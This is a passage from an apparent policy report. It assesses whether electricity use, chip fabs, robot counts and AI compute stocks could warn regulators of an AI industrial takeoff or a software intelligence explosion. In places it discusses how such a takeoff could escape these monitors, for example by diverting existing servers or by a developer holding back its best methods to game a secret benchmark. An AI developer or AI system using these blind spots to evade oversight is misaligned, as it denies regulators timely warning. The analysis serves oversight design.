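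Analysts can also estimate a data center's electricity use from permits for backup generators and sometimes from company statements. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that analysts cannot rely on permits and company publications alone, and that satellite images add an independent check.

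Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total site power. It estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Small sites are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans to count.

The main advantage of this method is that it could give a regulator a year or more of warning about new capacity. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and free satellite images are sharp enough to show the land being cleared at the start. The method could also pick up far fewer phantom projects than a connection queue does.

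### How fast AI's share is growing

AI accounts for a few percent of US electricity use, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%). Ostrovsky adds that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. The IEA found much slower growth in 2025, when electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%.

US data centres of all kinds use about 68 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, based on Smith and colleagues' growth rates. If AI's consumption doubled and accounted for the whole increase, AI used 68 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of US electricity. If AI had started at 3% and doubled, its additional consumption would have exceeded the total growth in US generation that year. So either AI's share was below 3% in 2025 or its consumption did not double, unless other demand fell.

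### How many chips a gigawatt can run

Analysts use H100-equivalents to add up different kinds of chip. One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip launched in 2022. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, which gives 1,750 watts for each H100. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run about 570,000 H100s.

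Newer chips do more computation with the same power. The table below works backwards from Epoch AI's estimates for real sites, including the projection in its *Google Omaha*. It assumes total site power is 1.3 times IT power, the average across the 96 sites.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per GW of total site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary site with only H100s | 570,000 | 770 MW | 570,000 |
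| Amazon, New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 610,000 |
| Google, Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 650,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 950,000 |
| Google, Omaha, projected for 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 1,760,000 |

Depending on its chips, a one-gigawatt site might run from 570,000 to nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If a law applied only to sites above 1 GW, the computing a site could run without being covered would roughly triple as owners replaced H100s with the chips that Google is likely to have in 2028. Epoch AI has found that computing capacity is also growing faster than power at the largest single data centre. Power doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3 times a year, while computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year.

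Korinek and McKelvey used projected electricity use to estimate AI computing across the United States, adjusting for the mix of chips in use each year. They estimate that it rose from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025, more than tripling each year. Because this estimate depends on projected electricity use, it is not an independent check on the electricity figures, but they found that an estimate from chip sales broadly agreed with it.

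As software improves, electricity use becomes a less reliable measure of what AI can do. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text response would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people keep finding more demanding uses, such as video generation and agents that work through long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Electricity use could therefore rise because AI has become more useful, or stay flat because it has become more efficient.

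### When total demand would look abnormal

Suppose AI uses 3% of a country's electricity, and everything else grows by 1% a year. If AI's consumption doubles, total demand grows in the first year by

(3% × 100%) + (97% × 1%) = about 4%.

AI's share is larger the following year, so the next doubling adds more.

| Year | AI's share at the end of the year, if its use doubles | Growth in total demand, if AI's use doubles | Growth in total demand, if AI's use rises by 50% |
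|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 11% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 19% | 11.7% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 32% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 48% | 32.9% | 7.4% |

The threshold for abnormal growth depends on the country. US generation was fairly flat from 2010 to 2020, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025), so even 2.7% growth in 2026 is high by recent standards. A 5% threshold would leave some room for a hot summer or a factory boom. AI's added demand would exceed it in the second year if its consumption doubled annually, and in the fourth year if it grew by 50% a year. If AI started from a 1.5% share, which fits the 2026 figures better, annual doubling would take three years to exceed the threshold.

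The IEA expects slower growth than either column assumes. It projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. At that rate, total demand in this example would grow by only 2.6% in the fifth year, and the alarm would not go off.

Annual doubling would also soon run into construction limits. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. By comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. A government that wants an earlier warning could require large data centres to report their metered electricity use, since a doubling in those figures would be obvious in the first year.

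### Gas turbines, heatwaves and idle servers

Grid data don't include electricity that a data centre generates for itself. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, quickly installed gas turbines on site to power Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found evidence of the turbines in nearby neighbourhoods, which had spikes in nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that gas turbines emit.

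E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites research firm Cleanview's finding that a third of planned US data centres would have their own power supply, mostly gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the projects it tracked there had begun clearing land or building. Air-quality permits and satellite images can provide some of the missing data on on-site power. However, turbine capacity overstates consumption, because a reliable supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

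Weather can cause a false alarm or hide a real rise. The EIA attributes part of the 2026 increase in generation to a hot summer and part of its lower forecast for 2027 to milder weather. Statisticians can estimate what demand would have been at normal temperatures, and a tripwire should use that estimate.

Electric cars are harder to separate out because their growth is also a lasting trend. Their electricity use rose by 38% worldwide in 2025, more than twice as fast as data centres' use, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Most of the 3% rise in total demand came from industry, household appliances and commercial buildings.

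Cryptocurrency mining creates a different problem because its electricity use looks much like a data centre's. Facilities Dive notes that the EIA's commercial sector includes bitcoin miners as well as large computing companies. In November 2025, the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) attributed rising demand in the region around Texas to data centres and cryptocurrency mining together. Smith and colleagues exclude mining, so their totals and the EIA's cover different activities. A sharp rise in the price of bitcoin could increase commercial demand without any growth in AI. If miners then replaced their machines with AI chips, electricity use might hardly change.

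New data centres may also stand unfinished or partly empty. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, when the project was already visible from space. Operators often request a larger connection than they need at first and install servers gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity, and Epoch AI expects the sites it tracks to use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average.

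AI servers use electricity even when idle. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power, though some industry experts told them it could be 50% where operators want instant responses. At 20%, a server that spends a fifth of its time answering users' requests at maximum power, and the rest idle, averages 36% of its maximum. It uses nearly half of that electricity while idle. If it worked all the time, it would do five times as much computing with less than three times as much electricity.

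### Which takeoffs would show up

An industrial takeoff would be very hard to miss in electricity data. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation grows by about 19% a year during the first doubling and 41% a year during the second. Heatwaves, electric cars and bitcoin could not cause growth close to that in a large, rich country. Orders for power equipment might show a takeoff earlier than generation does, since a shortage of turbines can hold consumption down while demand rises sharply. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, although data centres were not the only buyers.

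AI could replace many office workers without much effect on electricity use, so a government worried about unemployment among accountants, for example, should watch payrolls instead. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%, because the gains would come mainly in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, where growth needs relatively little extra energy. Its scenarios assume a boost to productivity, not the end of most human work, so they are of little use for predicting energy demand in an economy full of robots.

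A software intelligence explosion on existing chips would be even harder to detect. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models are busy 80% of the time, which leaves little room for their electricity use to rise. A company could free up more computing for research by diverting servers that normally handle customer requests, and the site's hourly load might then jump. But a regulator could not distinguish this from the launch of a popular product using the meter alone. A one-gigawatt site that went from 60% to 100% of its capacity and stayed there would use an extra 3.5 TWh a year, less than 0.1% of US generation.

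## Chip factories and robot production

Any additional chips that AI developers need must be made in chip factories, called fabs. Fabs are few, huge and slow to build, so outsiders can often see new computing power coming years ahead. An industrial takeoff would also have to speed up the building of fabs and of the robots that work in them, and a factory built in half the usual time would be hard to overlook.

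### From cleared land to finished chips

To build a chip factory, or fab, a chipmaker first chooses a site, gets permits and arranges for power and water. Builders put up the shell, and engineers fill it with machines. The most important are lithography machines, which shine a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer and repeat the process for many layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Many of the first chips off a new line are faulty, so engineers then spend a ramp-up period raising both the fab's output and the share of chips that work.

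TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts" (SemiWiki reprinted the remarks). According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, the company expects volume production at a new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona fab in the second half of that year, and at its second Japanese fab in 2028.

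Before a finished wafer can be used for AI, a packaging plant has to cut it into processors and mount each one next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory that other companies make in other fabs. If packaging or memory runs short, working processors sit in storage. Anyone forecasting AI computing power therefore has to track whichever of processors, packaging and memory is scarcest.

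The table gives rough lead times based on Wei's durations, assuming that most machines arrive in the last year of construction.

| Event | Where an outsider can see it | Time until the fab reaches full output |
|---|---|---|
| Builders clear the land | Permits, satellite images, industry lists | 3 to 5 years |
| Lithography machines arrive | ASML's quarterly sales | 1 to 3 years |
| Volume production begins | Company statements | 1 to 2 years |
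| Wafers ship in quantity | TSMC's monthly revenue | None |

### Orders, machines and revenue in 2026

SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, has the broadest coverage. Its *World Fab Forecast* (2026) tracks more than 1,600 fabs and production lines, including over 145 that do not exist yet and have "varying probabilities" of starting volume production. SEMI also forecasts spending on equipment for fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips. Its latest forecast, reported in BriefGlance's *Global 300mm Fab Equipment Spending to Surge Past $150B in 2027*, is $133 billion in 2026, up 18%, and $151 billion in 2027.

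ASML's figures cover fewer companies but are closer to the physical bottleneck. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, for a total of about 110 a year. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected this to fall short of demand, and that some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and even 2030. As Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, interest in a future order is not a sale, and customers can change their forecasts before delivery.

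Basing a tripwire on the total number of lithography machines sold would be a mistake. ASML sold 380 new machines in 2024 and only 300 in 2025, yet its income from machines rose by about 12% because it sold more of the expensive ones. In the first nine months of 2026 it sold 266, up from 206 in the same months of 2025. Chipmakers can also add capacity without buying new machines, by buying upgrades that let their existing ones process more wafers.

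Firm orders would make a better indicator, but ASML does not report them in every release. In January, ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than a year's sales, and €7.4 billion of new EUV orders in the fourth quarter. The backlog covers all its machines, so it does not show how many EUV machines are on order. The July release gives neither orders nor a backlog. A law that relied on either number would have needed a replacement indicator within months, or a clause requiring the company to keep reporting it.

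TSMC publishes its revenue about ten days after each month ends, much sooner than any national statistic. Sales in October 2026 were NT$586.9 billion (about $18 billion), 59.7% higher than a year earlier, and sales for the first ten months were up 43.3%, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). Revenue depends on prices and exchange rates as well as the number of wafers, and it includes many chips unrelated to AI data centres. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) attributes the October jump partly to Apple stocking up for its new iPhones.

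Capital spending reflects expectations further into the future. TSMC spent about $41 billion in 2025. At the start of 2026 it planned to spend $52 to 56 billion that year, and it later raised the plan to $60 to 64 billion. Morningstar interprets the increase as a response to cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. TSMC's spending therefore mostly reflects how much a few customers expect to buy, so anyone who tracks both it and the cloud companies' budgets is counting some of the same evidence twice.

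Packaging and memory are harder to track. 3DTested's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* reports that in January TSMC intended to put 10% to 20% of its capital spending into advanced packaging. At the current budget, that would be $6 billion to $13 billion, too wide a range for a threshold. SEMI expects chipmakers to spend $175 billion on equipment for memory fabs from 2027 to 2029, but this includes ordinary computer memory and the flash storage in phones. To track AI supply properly, a government would have to ask memory makers for their monthly output of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging plants for the number of processors they finish.

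### Construction time as a signal

All of these numbers could rise very quickly without any takeoff. Investors who expect AI to be profitable will pay for more fabs, and human crews will build them at the usual speed. ASML plans to make 30% more machines a year, which is a large expansion for heavy industry, but people can manage it with existing methods.

A large fall in construction time would be different evidence, because it reflects how fast machines and workers can do physical work, not how much buyers will pay for it. If TSMC went from bare ground to volume production in nine months, after decades when fabs took years, something about production itself would probably have changed.

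The number of fabs under construction can fall even as construction speeds up. SEMI expected companies to start building 18 fabs in 2025 (*Fab Forecast Article Archive*). If companies start 18 every year and each takes two and a half years to build, 45 are under construction at any time. If the construction time halves and the rate of starts stays the same, that number falls to about 23.

Money and determination can also shorten a project. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, note that very ambitious factories have been built in less than a year, such as Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which human workers built. Some chipmakers build an empty shell before they have customers for it, so a later "new" fab seems to take only months. A fair comparison would use the same kind of fab in the same country, measure time from groundbreaking, and record the hours of human labour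 as well as the completion date. Fewer labour hours per fab would be much better evidence of automation than an earlier opening.

So few fabs are finished each year that one fast project could be a fluke, and nobody knows how long a fab takes to build until it is finished. Timing each stage separately would help with both problems. Ramp-up deserves particular attention because much of it is engineers working out why chips fail. AI that could only do desk work might shorten that stage well before robots could pour concrete any faster.

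### Machines that build machines

The doubling time of a self-building stock of machines is how long the machines take to become twice as numerous using only what they produce themselves. The full form of Trammell's formula for growth under full automation also allows for machines wearing out:

growth rate = (saving rate × robots built per robot per year) − share of robots that wear out each year

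doubling time in years = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into making more robots. "Robots built per robot" assumes that robots do nothing but build other robots. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the growth compounds continuously. Suppose a tenth of the robots wear out each year.

| Robots built per robot per year | Saving rate | Growth rate | Doubling time |
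|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | Never |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 6.9 years |
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 1 year |
| 4 | 20% | 70% | 1 year |
| 4 | 80% | 310% | 2.7 months |

A one-year doubling time could therefore come from fairly slow robots whose owners reinvest nearly everything, or from robots four times as productive whose owners reinvest a fifth. A government could slow the first case with a tax on investment, but in the second the robots would multiply quickly even while consumers took most of the output.

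Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots could build more robots, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already have. That figure ignores compounding. Trammell's formula, which includes it, gives 1.4 years if all output is reinvested and nothing wears out. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for the cost of human labour, factories that run day and night, and much better management by AI, and estimate a year or less.

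This estimate assumes that all manufacturing could switch to making factories. A breakfast cereal plant can't, and the value it adds is weak evidence of how fast a machine-tool plant could copy itself. The adjustment for AI management, which might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, is also a guess about systems that do not exist.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched an above-average worker and ran around the clock might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks from a similar calculation, almost entirely because Binder's robot costs $30,000.

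A robot's payback time is shorter than the robot population's doubling time, though, because the price of one robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A population that doubled in five months would need whole new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it again because AI would replace the human engineers. They put less weight on this method, and their appendix concludes more vaguely that early doublings would take "a few years".

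*The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that the doublings will get faster. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled one to ten times, and the paper estimates that the growth rate of robots would double after the robot population had doubled one to five times. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. Any number of doublings would then fit into six years, though physical limits would end the series before then. One reader of the paper objected that a factory powered by solar panels must first collect the energy needed to build its copy, so the shortest possible doubling time may be longer than the paper suggests.

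The first one or two doublings matter most for a tripwire. If each takes about a year, a government that collects robot figures annually would learn of the first when the second was well under way.

### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts more than 4 million robots in factories worldwide. Davidson and Hadshar report that the most recent doubling took six years, or about 12% growth a year. At that rate, a stock of 4 million grows by nearly half a million robots a year, after subtracting those retired. To double in two years instead, it would have to grow by about 1.7 million in the first year, so a serious acceleration would show up quickly in installation figures.

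Nearly all of these are specialised machines, such as arms that weld car bodies, and people still design, install and repair them. Their number could double just because car makers built more plants. Humanoid robots are closer to what the theory describes, but companies had made fewer than 100,000 of them by 2025, even on a generous count. Fast growth from such a small base means little. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years at some stage without building their own successors. Even if the number of humanoids also doubled every two years, it would take more than a decade to reach 4 million.

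A robot count could also miss the start of an industrial takeoff. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers from moment to moment through phones and sensors. They estimate that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and that twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over desk jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold without any more robots. I doubt the gain would be that large, since the best firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, but even a doubling of output would be extraordinary. It would show up in data on factory output and hours worked, even if robot sales didn't rise.

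### The share of cost that goes to capital

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tries to measure whether machines can reproduce without people, which robot numbers and construction times do not show directly. Its measure, which it calls the network-adjusted private capital share, is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up as payment for capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, none of the money would pay for human work, and the machines would form a complete self-reproducing loop.

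Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $20 as the return on its own machines and buildings, and spends $60 on parts. If 40% of the price of the parts goes to capital further down the supply chain, that adds $24, and the robot's supply-chain capital share is 44%. If the maker then automates its assembly line completely, the $20 that went to workers goes to the owners of machines, and the share rises to 64%. The other $36 still pays miners, lorry drivers and workers at the parts suppliers.

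In July 2026, the Lab found that the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry was also flat and below a peak from earlier this century. Both got a neutral rating. On this evidence, electronics production is no closer to running without people than it was before the AI boom.

The measure has two serious drawbacks as a tripwire. First, it depends on the national accounts and is subject to their delays, because statisticians need to know what each industry buys from every other and how each divides its income. Second, accountants count profit as income from capital, so a shortage can raise the capital share of electronics even if every fab employs as many people as before. TSMC's operating profit, for example, was 58.7% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, because customers badly wanted its chips. Also requiring a fall in the hours of labour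 per unit of output could keep a shortage from setting off the tripwire.

### Subsidies, China and the chip cycle

Governments subsidize some fabs because they want chips made at home. In 2025, SEMI expected public incentives to raise equipment investment in Japan, Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia by more than 60% between 2024 and 2028. Part of that investment will duplicate existing capacity in Taiwan or Korea, and a change of government can end a project that made sense only with a subsidy. An index of planned fabs should give little weight to a project until its owner has ordered machines.

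The chip industry is also known for building too much and then stopping, and forecasts of its spending change quickly. In March 2024, SEMI expected spending on 300-millimetre equipment to reach $137 billion in 2027. It lowered that forecast to $120 billion in 2025 (I-Connect007, *SEMI Reports Global 300mm Fab Equipment Spending Expected to Total $374 Billion*) and raised it to $151 billion in 2026. A tripwire set at $130 billion in forecast spending would have been triggered in 2024, reset in 2025 and triggered again in 2026. Wei said in January that he was "also very nervous" about AI demand, even though his company is spending more than anyone expected.

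Growth in fabs can also understate growth in AI. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI computing more than tripled each year up to 2025, much faster than anyone could add EUV machines. This was possible because chip designs improved and because wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and laptops were used for AI chips. Once AI chips use most of the advanced wafers, this second source of growth will run out, and the speed at which people or machines can build fabs will matter much more.

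Chip production is harder to track in China. According to I-Connect007, ASML expected in October 2025 that its sales there would fall significantly in 2026. The fall could mean that Chinese chipmakers were building less, that export controls had stopped them from buying ASML's machines, or that they had begun to use Chinese machines, which are not in ASML's accounts. Satellite images can show a new factory but not how many working chips it produces.

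Factory data are least useful for detecting a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research, returns to research matched recent estimates, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. TSMC takes longer than that to build a fab.

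## The stock of AI computing power

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist, how fast the number is growing and roughly who holds them. They have a much harder time finding out how good the software running on those chips is, which is what a software intelligence explosion would change.

### An inventory of chips

The stock follows the same arithmetic as any inventory:

stock at end of year = stock at start + (chips sold × performance per chip) − performance of retired chips

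Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, measures performance in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of operations on 8-bit numbers that a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do. By this measure, Nvidia's B200 equals about two and a half H100s, and the older A100 about a third of one.

The table adds up Epoch AI's median estimates of shipments for each type of chip. For the last quarter of 2025, it uses the total of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. It also assumes that owners retire chips three years after buying them, the short end of the three to six years that Epoch AI considers likely for Nvidia chips.

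| Year | Stock at start (millions of H100-equivalents) | Added | Retired | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 6.9 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 20.8 |

The figures leave out chips sold before 2022 and cover Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so they slightly overstate early growth.

Epoch AI ignores retirements, which hardly matter while sales grow this quickly but would matter a lot if sales stopped growing. At constant sales of 14.2 million a year, the stock would level off at about 43 million if chips lasted three years and 85 million if they lasted six.

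Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### Revenue and known clusters

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it splits the company's revenue from AI computing between types of chip, using executives' comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price for that type. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had sold 4 million chips from the H100's generation and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation outside China up to October 2025, compared with 4.3 million and 2.5 million in Epoch AI's model.

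The estimates for other companies are weaker. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips (TPUs) it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Google's supplier Broadcom and a model of what each chip costs to make. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon. Most of its 90% intervals run from about the median divided by 1.5 to the median times 1.5. If the estimate of the whole stock were off by that much while the stock tripled every year, the stock would cross a threshold more than four months earlier or later than the estimate indicated.

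Analysts can also add up the clusters they know about. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems that, when they started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. It compared their total capacity with chip production and sales, and estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's satellite survey now covers around 46%. An index that added up known sites could have tripled over that period because analysts got better at finding them. A list of clusters is useful for locating chips and setting a minimum for the total, but sales estimates are a better guide to growth.

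### What counts as unusual growth

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its October 2026 analysis, which uses data from 2024 onward, found growth of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI attributes part of the difference to 2023, when demand for the H100 surged after ChatGPT's release and sales grew roughly sixfold. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will reach about 35 million H100-equivalents, and the stock will end the year at around 55 million.

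A tripwire set at fourfold annual growth in sales would have gone off in 2023 because of a popular new product. Quarterly figures are even more erratic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the number of chips rose by about 65% and the newer ones were more powerful. Four such quarters would mean sixteenfold annual growth. Sales may also seem to slow while customers wait for the next generation. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. A tripwire should therefore compare whole years.

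By the late 2020s, fourfold annual growth in AI computing power would be much harder to explain as a product cycle. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers can outgrow everyone else only until they use most of the world's AI chips. In its example, two companies that start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power every year, while the total triples, would have about 80% within five years. They could then keep quadrupling only if the total did too. That would require spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up economic growth.

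The stock of AI computing power therefore has one fairly good threshold for an industrial takeoff. If it quadrupled two years in a row from such a high base, the economy would probably have changed already, so the signal would come late.

### Owners, tenants and idle chips

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Customs records suggest that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

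OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so a list of owners would not reliably show which company could start a software explosion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or not.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
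| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running, depending on how long installation takes. The rest went to advertising and recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and many other users.

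Rented capacity can change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is equal to a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but the deal added no chips to the world stock. A government that wanted to track one developer's computing power would need to see its rental contracts.

A tripwire based on a developer's computing power would also have to specify which chips count as the developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including the chips Microsoft uses for this would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%.

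The stock counts chips regardless of how heavily they are used. An H100 waiting in a rack for a network cable counts as much as one that runs experiments all night. When Korinek and McKelvey used chip sales to check their estimate of US computing, they had to assume that chips were used equally heavily throughout the period.

The stock also does not show whether chips are training models, serving customers or running research experiments. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development, so it could have nearly doubled the computing power for research and development by cutting off its customers. That would be commercially disastrous, but a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might consider it worthwhile.

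### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, including better model designs, training methods and use of data. This is called algorithmic progress. Korinek and McKelvey used an estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for training falls by about two thirds a year. At that rate, the same chips can do training work that would have taken about three times as many chips a year earlier.

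Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. It is the amount of hardware the old methods would have needed for the same results. If the stock of chips triples and efficiency triples, effective compute grows ninefold.

Suppose AI speeds up software research. At twice the normal pace, a year brings two years' worth of progress, so efficiency grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At four times the normal pace, it grows by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

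| Year | Growth in chips | Pace of software progress | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | Normal | 3× | 9× |
| 2 | 3× | Twice normal | 9× | 27× |
| 3 | 3× | Four times normal | 81× | 243× |

After three years, developers have 27 times as many chips and about 59,000 times as much effective compute. If software progress had stayed at its normal pace, they would have the same number of chips but only 729 times as much effective compute as at the start. No threshold for the physical stock could distinguish these cases, which is the main way a compute tripwire fails. Laws that apply to models trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP have the same weakness.

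The tripling is only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues made their estimate before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, and the pace may have changed since. Efficiency gains may also depend on model size. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms suited to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, might be bad for the far larger GPT-4. If so, no single multiplier converts physical compute into effective compute for every developer.

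Estimates based on the use of models are much higher than those based on training. The 94% annual price fall that Korinek and McKelvey calculated amounts to a 16-fold gain, because the price of a given amount of text fell 35-fold a year while answers became 2.2 times longer. Cheaper chips account for part of the 16-fold gain, so it doesn't measure algorithms alone. But training and use can improve at different speeds, and a software explosion depends on both, because developers have to train better AI researchers and then run many copies of them.

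A regulator could get around some of this by asking each developer how much compute it needs to train a model to a fixed score on a test that the regulator keeps secret. If the historical rate continues, the figure should fall by about two thirds a year. If it fell by 90% in six months, the regulator would know that something had changed, even if the developer hadn't bought any chips. A developer could still game the measure by holding back its best methods.

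### Whether experiments need ever more compute

The physical stock of chips would matter more if it limited how fast software could improve. AI research needs thinking, which AI could supply in enormous quantities, but it also needs compute for experiments. Suppose a company suddenly gained a million excellent automated researchers but no additional chips for testing their ideas. The researchers might choose better experiments and learn more from each, or they might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

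Whitfill and Wu model the rate at which algorithms improve as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, K is research compute, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI do, and F combines K and L into one quantity of research effort. The constant θ sets the scale. λ is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. As algorithms get better, proportional improvements get easier if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1.

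F depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace compute. The table shows how much research effort would grow if compute stayed fixed and the two inputs started with equal weight in the formula.

| Increase in thinking | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.6× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 100× | 35× | 2.0× | 1× |
| 1,000× | 330× | 2.0× | 1× |

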